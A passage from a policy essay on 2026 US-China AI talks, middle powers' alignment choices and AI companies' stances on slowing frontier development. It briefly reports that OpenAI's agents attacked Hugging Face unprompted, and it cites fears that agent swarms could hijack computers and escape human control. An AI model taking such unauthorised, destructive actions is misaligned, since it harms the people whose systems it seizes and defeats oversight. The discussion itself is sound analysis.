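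Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September, where Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". This description is not very informative, because Chinese officials used the same words about farm trade talks two months later.

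Four days after the session, Xi arrived in Washington. The two governments then published separate accounts of what the leaders had agreed. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's wording.

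| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The ministry writes "AI" |

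The two accounts differ only on the name. The leaders agreed to talk, to talk again in November and to create a way of reporting incidents. Neither account includes limits on developing or selling AI, inspection rights or a definition of an incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who on each side would send and receive the reports.

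Trump made clear that the deal would not slow the United States down, telling reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News, he also said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". He felt able to talk to China because the United States was ahead, and he would share little with it for the same reason.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions about the balance from these talks, and agreeing to meet is consistent with either one. Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead allows him to approve them. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

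### The November meeting in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi received Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November as planned, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's dangers and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

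The next day Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

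The two versions do not contradict each other, but only the American one includes a rule about military operations. Bessent left open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the campaign as a whole. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Biden and Xi had already made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

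Neither country seems to have sacrificed anything for the new understanding. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have also tried to use AI to make decisions faster than an opponent can. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Both sides accepted the same loose principle and neither gave up a programme, so this was a mild form of cooperation.

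### Whether the promised exchange took place

Whether the two governments met the November deadline depends on what they meant by an exchange. The Korea Times took the deadline to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. AI was on the agenda there, so on that reading they met the deadline.

But officials seem to have planned a separate session. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November, as part of the same trade consultations as the first. Whether that session took place is still unconfirmed.

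The session would matter more than the presidents' hour together, because it was supposed to settle the details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so they planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary lists three:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
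- which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if it fails to
- how to give China a full part in discussions of AI, and other countries more of a say

The second item would make using the incident channel an obligation rather than an option. There is no public evidence so far that Washington has accepted such an obligation, and Trump opposes global regulation.

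### The words "super intelligence"

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because, he says, "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term. Beijing responded courteously that it valued Washington's use of the phrase.

The courtesy is at most a very weak sign of accommodation, though a weaker state may adopt a stronger one's language as a small act of submission. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" throughout its own account of the same summit, and Xi's published remarks in Shenzhen two months later also used the ordinary term. VOA, which the American government funds, has gone further than Beijing in adopting "SI", and now tells readers that SI is "commonly known as artificial intelligence".

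The politeness is easy to explain without the AI gap. Trump cares about the name, China lost nothing by agreeing with him, and it wanted tariff cuts from him that week. If China renamed the dialogue in its own documents, that would be slightly better evidence, but still only of politeness. The difference in wording is also a practical danger, because if the incident channel is for "super intelligence" in one text and "AI" in another, officials could one day disagree about whether it covers a small but harmful system.

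### Why the two governments are talking

One explanation is fear of accidents. After the attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer, Christopher LaRoche asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not deliberate. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also warns that one side could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. He also said that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

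Trade is the main alternative explanation. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and the same two officials lead both, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in September. At the Washington summit the presidents also agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their truce until 10 January 2027. Trump had domestic reasons to want good news. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi was hosting a major summit and had reason to keep it calm.

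Fear of accidents better explains what the two sides chose to discuss, since an incident channel would be an odd choice for leaders who only wanted a pleasant technology announcement. Trade better explains the timing and pace. The new Board of Trade first met on 13 November, and its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* (2026). By comparison, the AI dialogue has had one confirmed session.

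Events in January will help separate the two motives. If the trade truce collapses but the AI channel survives, fear of accidents is probably enough to support cooperation by itself. If both collapse, the channel was mostly a by-product of the trade talks.

Neither explanation requires one side to think the other is too strong to resist. Two equal countries could fear the same accident, and a country with a large lead could still be harmed by a rival's runaway agent.

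### What deference would have looked like

None of the four kinds of act that would count as deference appears in the public record of these episodes.

China has promoted its own AI rules, whereas a country deferring to the United States would have accepted American rules or capped its own training runs. At the 2025 Asia-Pacific summit, Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials suggested could be based in Shanghai, and in 2026 he offered the BRICS group of large emerging economies a shared community for open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran.

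Beijing could also have bought H200s in bulk and cut its support for Chinese chipmakers, or stopped contesting the American controls. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that on 13 November Foreign Minister Wang Yi was still urging cooperation on AI and opposing the tendency to treat it as a security matter. He asked for access but did not offer to accept American terms in return.

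A leader could also defer in a separate dispute, and Taiwan would be the most important case. In Shenzhen, Xi again pressed the United States on the island. Xinhua reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence. Earlier presidents had said the same, so this was not a new concession, and there is no sign that Chinese progress in AI prompted the statement.

Deference is hardest to detect when a government defers by choosing not to act. In October 2025 Beijing answered a new American export rule with its rare-earth controls within ten days. In November 2026 it objected to the rules on remote access but still welcomed Trump three days later. If Beijing never retaliates, Chinese leaders may have concluded that they had more to lose from a technology fight than a year earlier. They may also have wanted to protect the truce and a summit they were hosting, or decided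 that losing access to rented American chips would help Huawei. Only a record of their discussions could show which reason mattered most.

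## How other governments choose between the two powers

Most governments are already so far behind in frontier AI that they have no realistic way to catch up, a position that Washington and Beijing only fear ending up in. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. A government that could just afford a frontier model today would therefore need 8 to 43 times as much money three years from now.

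These governments can align with one power, take technology from both or build what they can at home. Most do some of each.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* lists eight first partners: Australia, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. One of the group's aims is to "reduce coercive dependencies", according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*, and China's control of rare earths is the obvious example. The State Department denies that it wants to isolate anyone. By late summer 2026, 24 countries had signed the founding declaration, which is not legally binding.

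India signed the US-led Pax Silica on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026) writes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the decision was foreseeable but its speed was not. Trade may explain the timing. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) connects the signing with disputes over tariffs and energy that had little to do with AI. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) calls the signing another sign that India and the United States were resetting ties after a turbulent year.

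India gained better relations with Washington and made no enforceable concessions. Punjab Outlook's *United States and India Sign Pax Silica Declaration* describes India's contribution as skilled workers, mineral processing and investment in AI infrastructure. India also has a border dispute with China. By joining an American-led group, it may be balancing against China, the country it fears more, as Walt's theory would predict, rather than submitting to American AI.

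A second text, the San Francisco Declaration, followed on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the declaration, in which the United States and nine other governments call the protection of sensitive AI technologies and infrastructure a shared endeavour. They plan five working groups and reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government to decide what it restricts. The declaration neither requires them to stop buying Chinese technology nor guarantees them American models. A footnote explains that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence", so they could sign a text that uses Trump's term and still use their own.

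The UAE has given up more than India and received more. According to *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, Abu Dhabi traded its hopes of full technological independence for privileged access to American AI and became the first foreign partner in the Stargate data centre project. G42, its leading AI company, had already sold its Chinese holdings and begun to remove Chinese hardware under American pressure, giving up ties that the country had chosen to build. Chatham House considers the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state" because its capital and energy helped it win good terms.

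### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), deals more with rules and development aid than with supply chains. Representatives of 29 countries founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among them, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

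The members get a voice in a new organisation that Washington does not lead, and some will get training. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If China's 28 fellow founders shared all the places equally, each would receive about 36 a year.

In return, members mostly give China legitimacy. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review describes WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

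Countries can join WAICO without adopting Chinese AI, because its founding agreement, as Xinhua summarises it, commits members to cooperate on safe and fair AI but does not oblige them to use any country's models. Chinese open-weight models are also available to countries that never joined, and the shared open-source community Xi offered to BRICS would likewise spread Chinese AI through open models.

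Nobody abroad can switch off a model that a government has downloaded, so open weights give Beijing less control over users than closed models give Washington. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China could restrict later models, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Countries that relied on them would keep the old version while others adopted newer models.

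### Ties with both sides

Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) listed it as a Pax Silica member in June. Three weeks later, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev was in Shanghai, praising China's leadership in setting up WAICO. Kazakhstan gave up very little to join either group, and it will already be a member if one of them becomes important.

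India and the UAE hedge as well, since both belong to BRICS and both signed the San Francisco Declaration. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats India, Singapore and South Korea as swing states that delay decisions, align with a great power only on selected issues, and act as go-betweens when others negotiate rules. All three signed the declaration, and this could be selective alignment or the start of a firmer choice. They will have stopped hedging if they begin to turn down Chinese AI that they would otherwise have bought.

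Chatham House warns that a government which hedges by buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, and that it needs skilled staff to make their systems work together. Its main example, Japan, combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with Japanese-language models for government use. This protects Japan better against the failure of one company than against a dispute with Washington, because Japan would still depend on the United States for chips and access to frontier models.

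### Europe's attempt to get Mythos

European governments learned in 2026 that an alliance with the United States did not guarantee them access to the best American models. When Anthropic began sharing Claude Mythos in April, the British government's AI Security Institute was the only known recipient outside the United States, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two sides then had to settle the terms, including how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model.

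Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic also told the European Commission it needed Washington's permission. On 12 June, Washington had blocked the company's Mythos and Fable models by requiring a licence for any foreign user. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, whom Anthropic could not quickly separate from other users, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. Washington exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and foreign users regained access to Fable, the more widely used model, on 1 July.

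President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The Commission kept negotiating, and by 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the British institute had not received the new version either. Even an early tester from a close ally could therefore be left without the latest version.

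The EU had OpenAI as a supplier as well as Anthropic. OpenAI had given it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing GPT-6 Astra too. Having two suppliers improves Europe's bargaining position with each company, but the US government can restrict both.

### Building at home

The Global Positioning System is a useful precedent. The United States degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived a system of their own, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that if one state controls a technology the whole world needs, even its friends will build their own version, because they can never fully trust its assurances. But a frontier model can fall behind within months,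 while a navigation system can remain useful for years after it is built.

France has backed Mistral, which develops its own language models. This gives France a domestic supplier that the US government cannot order to stop serving French ministries, though Mistral is not at the frontier. A country can easily lose such a company to a foreign buyer. Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House considers Britain's failure to keep it a major strategic loss.

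The Netherlands has stronger leverage in a narrower field. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. That monopoly has not freed the country from American influence. Since 2019, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government has withheld permission to sell those machines to China.

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) argues that almost no state can control every part of the AI supply chain, and that states are really choosing between forms of "managed dependency". Späth thinks middle powers can manage without their own frontier models as long as open models keep catching up with the frontier within months. Segal also doubts that middle powers can achieve AI independence. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments keep control of where models run, what data they use and who operates them, and leave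 frontier training to others. They also suggest negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as a backup and shared regional computing.

### Russia since 2017

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world. He said he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. No other national leader had linked AI so plainly with a decisive strategic advantage.

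Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, and the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have built language models, but none competes with the leading American or Chinese ones. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western sanctions restricted its supply of chips and many of its programmers left the country. Around the end of 2024, Putin instructed his government and Sberbank to work with China on AI, and in July 2026 Russia became a founding member of WAICO.

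A leader who fully believed Putin's claim would be alarmed to depend on a powerful neighbour for AI. Putin may have been encouraging students rather than stating a doctrine, or he may have meant it and been unable to act on it. Russia revived its own satellite navigation system, but a frontier model needs chips that Russia can neither make nor easily buy. Russia's conduct is poor evidence that it defers to China, because it had no feasible programme to give up.

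The war in Ukraine may also have changed what Moscow wants from AI. Späth counts more than 200 companies in Ukraine's defence industry that help make AI-powered drones, some of which can lock onto moving targets without a pilot. Neither Russia nor Ukraine needs to lead in frontier AI to use such weapons.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al.) examines what middle powers should expect if the superpowers race to superintelligence. It assumes that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the race ends with an attack by the trailing superpower, a loss of human control, or a decisive strategic advantage for the leading one.

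Middle powers can do little to prevent this on their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or machines, but the authors expect the superpowers to replace those supplies within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to retaliate, but such threats would be vague, and a government would have no small first step it could take to show that it is serious.

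The remaining option is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins, which Amadori and co-authors call the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the patron must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. It must then choose to respect its ally's sovereignty, because the ally could no longer resist. If, to use invented numbers, the chances of these four things were 60%, 70%, 80% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it, the wager would succeed about 17% of the time.

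That shows that siding with a superpower is dangerous, but not that neutrality is better. A war or a loss of control would also harm neutral countries, and a victorious superpower might treat them worse than its allies. Whether siding with it is better than neutrality depends on how much it would value the loyalty of allies it no longer needed. The paper therefore recommends that middle powers jointly prevent the race through a binding agreement instead of choosing a side. It acknowledges that its argument is much weaker if progress slows before AI can automate AI research.

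### Adoption, neutrality and leverage

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advises middle powers to stop chasing frontier AI and compete instead on how well their governments and industries use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, which published the paper, lists the problems it leaves open, including how to secure lasting access to imported models and how to support workers if AI moves income from domestic wages to investors abroad. The access problem is especially serious because the better a country becomes at using foreign AI, the more it loses if the supplier withdraws it.

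Leicht had already asked whether countries could avoid taking sides, in an essay for AI Frontiers, *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). He thinks it depends on how the great powers use their technology:

- If both restrict their best AI for military reasons, a middle power must choose a patron and prove that it can keep secrets.
- If both mainly want to sell AI, a middle power can buy from either as long as it has something to sell in return.
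- If the United States restricts its AI while China spreads its own cheaply, a middle power must choose between a costly place near the frontier and an easier arrangement with Beijing.

The events of 2026 look most like the last case, with Washington restricting Mythos and Chinese companies releasing open weights. But governments do not yet have to pick one side, since Kazakhstan, India and the UAE still have formal ties with both. The choice would become harder if the United States offered its best models only to countries that gave up Chinese ones.

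Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers help the United States compete with China in exchange for guaranteed access to AI. They could host data centres, invest in AI companies and offer diplomatic support. To bargain credibly, they would also need to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if Washington refused. Later they might demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. They might also demand that superintelligent systems be designed to refuse to help crush other countries.

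The plan addresses the commitment problem by giving allies something to use against the United States after it has pulled ahead. Its weakness is that Washington might not believe a threat by Japan or South Korea to switch to China, because both rely on American troops for their defence. Patell and Guest also found in their study of American restraint that developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Forethought concedes that a binding version would require the United States to hand military and political power to AI permanently.

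In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) suggests that countries with complementary strengths can gain leverage less confrontationally by forming small partnerships. This requires governments to see the problem in time, but Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that many middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing. A government that underestimates this can become dependent without deciding to.

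### When dependence becomes deference

Dependence on a supplier becomes deference when the prospect of losing the supply makes a country give way on something it would otherwise contest.

| Government | What it depends on | Whether it has given way |
|---|---|---|
| India | American trade and technology | No public sign, and it remains in BRICS |
| UAE | American chips and models | Yes, on its leading AI company's Chinese ties, in exchange for large benefits |
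| Netherlands | American security and parts for ASML's machines | Yes, on sales to China, but not because of America's lead in AI models |
| European Union | American models and cloud services | No public sign, and it kept pressing for access |

The UAE comes closest to deference, but its choice also looks like a good trade given what it received. The Dutch government had its own security concerns about China, and Washington's leverage in 2019 did not come from the American lead in AI models. An observer would need to know what each government would have done if it had expected no American penalty to distinguish deference from a bargain or a shared interest.

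The clearest evidence would be a government that defends a digital tax or a rule for AI companies, then drops it without being offered anything in return after the supplier's government threatens to withdraw AI models.

Chatham House recommends "informed dependence", in which a government puts the terms of its access to foreign AI systems in writing, keeps experts who can evaluate those systems, and arranges other suppliers in advance. A government that could afford these precautions but dropped them to please its patron would be deferring before any dispute began.

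Any deal that gives the EU access to Mythos 5.1 could show whether its dependence has led it to defer to the United States. Agreeing on security rules that American users must also follow would be an ordinary arrangement with a supplier. The EU would be deferring if it got the model only after weakening an unrelated law that it had defended against American objections.

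## How AI companies respond to a lead or a lag

Private companies build almost all frontier AI, and they know how good their next models are before any government does. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the measured American lead, but this is a guess that only the companies could check.

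Companies also tell politicians what the lead depends on. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the Biden administration had been too slow to extend the lead. He told senators that if they remembered one point, it should be about access to advanced chips. Anthropic also repeats warnings from officials, quoting Vance and American intelligence agencies in its statement on open-weight models. When a senator hears the same warning from a company and an official, the two may therefore not be independent.

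AI companies can benefit financially from some of these beliefs. The newsletter Nonzero argued in February 2026 that powerful people in American debate have an interest in promoting a dark view of China, and noted that AI companies can donate to think tanks and politicians. A company's claims, like a president's, are more convincing when acting on them would cost it money.

### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

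In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models improve. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The best argument for the change is that one company stopping alone may do little for safety while its rivals continue. But requiring a significant lead makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

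Three months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called on Washington to slow China's AI development. The paper argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also describes a scenario in which Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies use American chips to catch up with or overtake American ones. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety tests.

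The paper argues that a lead is necessary to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and that safety talks with China will go best when the American advantage is large. It gives no example of a lead having that effect. Katzke and Futerman's model of the trust dilemma suggests that a lead could instead be dangerous, because a rival that thinks it has lost has more reason to attack. A modest lead in commercial models would probably bring neither concessions nor an attack, but either could follow if Chinese leaders came to see the lead as decisive.

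Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress in the United States too. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

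Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes options for this third step that range from banning certain dangerous uses to limiting how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei wants any deal to be either well verified or so narrow that cheating would not give either side an existential military advantage. A narrow deal would avoid the worst of the commitment problem, because neither side would be staking its survival on the other's promise.

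China limits how far the second step can go. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's condition that a slowdown within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. Amodei writes that if democracies slow by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, but this doesn't answer Qian's question of how large is enough. His condition for countries is much the same as the rule Anthropic had adopted for itself in February, that only a party with a lead can reasonably hold back.

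Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, because China could use AI-driven drones, for example, to dominate democracies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei does not explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long, and that drones also require factories, minerals and trained soldiers. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China's AI will stay under the state's control. Amodei acknowledges that Chinese projects could lose control of their AI, but he gives little reason to think that they would avoid this and go on to conquer anyone.

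### How far a slowdown would use up the lead

In setting his limit, Amodei seems to assume that China would keep its present pace if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's article disputes this, comparing Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. These developers can copy American models and methods, and they can buy training materials more cheaply a few months later.

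The article estimates that China's lag of 6 to 7 months would double to 13 or 14 if its companies could not use distillation. The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months, and the institute thinks distillation cuts that lead in half. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the estimate is rough.

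If American AI companies slow down, how long their lead lasts depends partly on whether Chinese companies slow down too. Suppose the lead is worth seven months of progress at today's pace. If American companies slow to half speed and Chinese companies do not slow at all, the lead lasts 14 months. If Chinese companies slow to three-quarters of their present speed because they have less American work to learn from, it lasts 28 months. These speeds are invented for illustration.

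The effect of an American slowdown also depends on its type. In ChinaTalk's view, limiting the computing power that American companies may use would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it. If American companies kept building models but tested them longer before release, Chinese companies would have less to copy and the true gap might not shrink. Anthropic's goals are also in tension. If it succeeds in stopping distillation, China will fall further behind, but China's remaining progress will depend less on American models, so an American slowdown will do less to slow it.

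### What the other companies stand to gain

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters.

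Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. At the time, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserves companies' relative positions benefits the leader. OpenAI could slow down without losing ground to Anthropic, and after the Hugging Face attack it had reason to prefer industry-wide rules to rules aimed at OpenAI.

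Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). A common limit could keep Meta behind the leaders, so he benefits if Meta makes its own decisions about delays. Musk's company also trails, yet he supported Amodei, so a company's place in the race doesn't determine its attitude. Delaying a model costs money, so Meta's delay is better evidence of caution than any of the endorsements.

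Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, sold chips to most of the competitors. He lobbied for chip exports to China and for open-source AI, which both served Nvidia's interests (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia live updates*, 2026). A general slowdown would have reduced demand for his chips, and tighter export controls would have closed a market. He also had unusual access to the president. At a conference session on AI safety and regulation in August, he put a call from Trump on speakerphone, and Trump told him and the audience, "I'm with you all the way".

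Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and Huang denied compromising national security. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) suggests that his departure could have far-reaching consequences for export policy. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to chips four days after he resigned, but officials had probably begun drafting them before then. If Washington now becomes stricter about chip sales while the measured gap stays the same, that will suggest that Huang's lobbying had mattered more than estimates of the lead.

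### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. They earn little from doing so. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Giving a model away makes more sense for a company that is behind. It cannot charge as much as the leader for a weaker product, and a Chinese company may also lack the chips to serve many foreign users. If it releases the model's weights, customers can run the model on their own computers, and the company gains a reputation and a community of developers who build on its work. Kumari, citing Fortune, reports that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens were experimenting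 with Chinese models.

Open weights shorten the time in which the leader can charge a high price for a new ability. One measurement firm cited by Fortune found that some Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracked at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. The leader can still charge a high price for the hardest quarter of tasks and, judging by the revenue figures, does so very successfully. But it can no longer count on customers or foreign governments to depend on it for everyday work.

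Open weights are less useful to anyone trying to build the next model, because, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, developers seldom publish their training data and code along with the weights. Open weights also do little to ease American fears about security. Anthropic argues in its statement on open-weight models that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army.

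It is unclear how long Chinese companies will keep releasing their model weights. In May, Anthropic wrote that they seemed to be keeping their best models private, but in July Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A speaker on ChinaTalk's podcast thought that Xi's praise of openness in Shanghai that month might turn out to be the peak of official support, because Beijing could change its mind when a Chinese model became as good at hacking as Mythos. A Chinese company that took the lead would also have less commercial reason to release the weights of its best models.

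### A DeepSeek researcher on why he keeps racing

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, a DeepSeek researcher named Liu Shengyu published a blog post that spread widely in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates long passages from it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes a model run efficiently on a chip, and he expects AI to match him within six months to a year. He wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because other companies would build the same systems even if he slowed down or sabotaged his employer's training.

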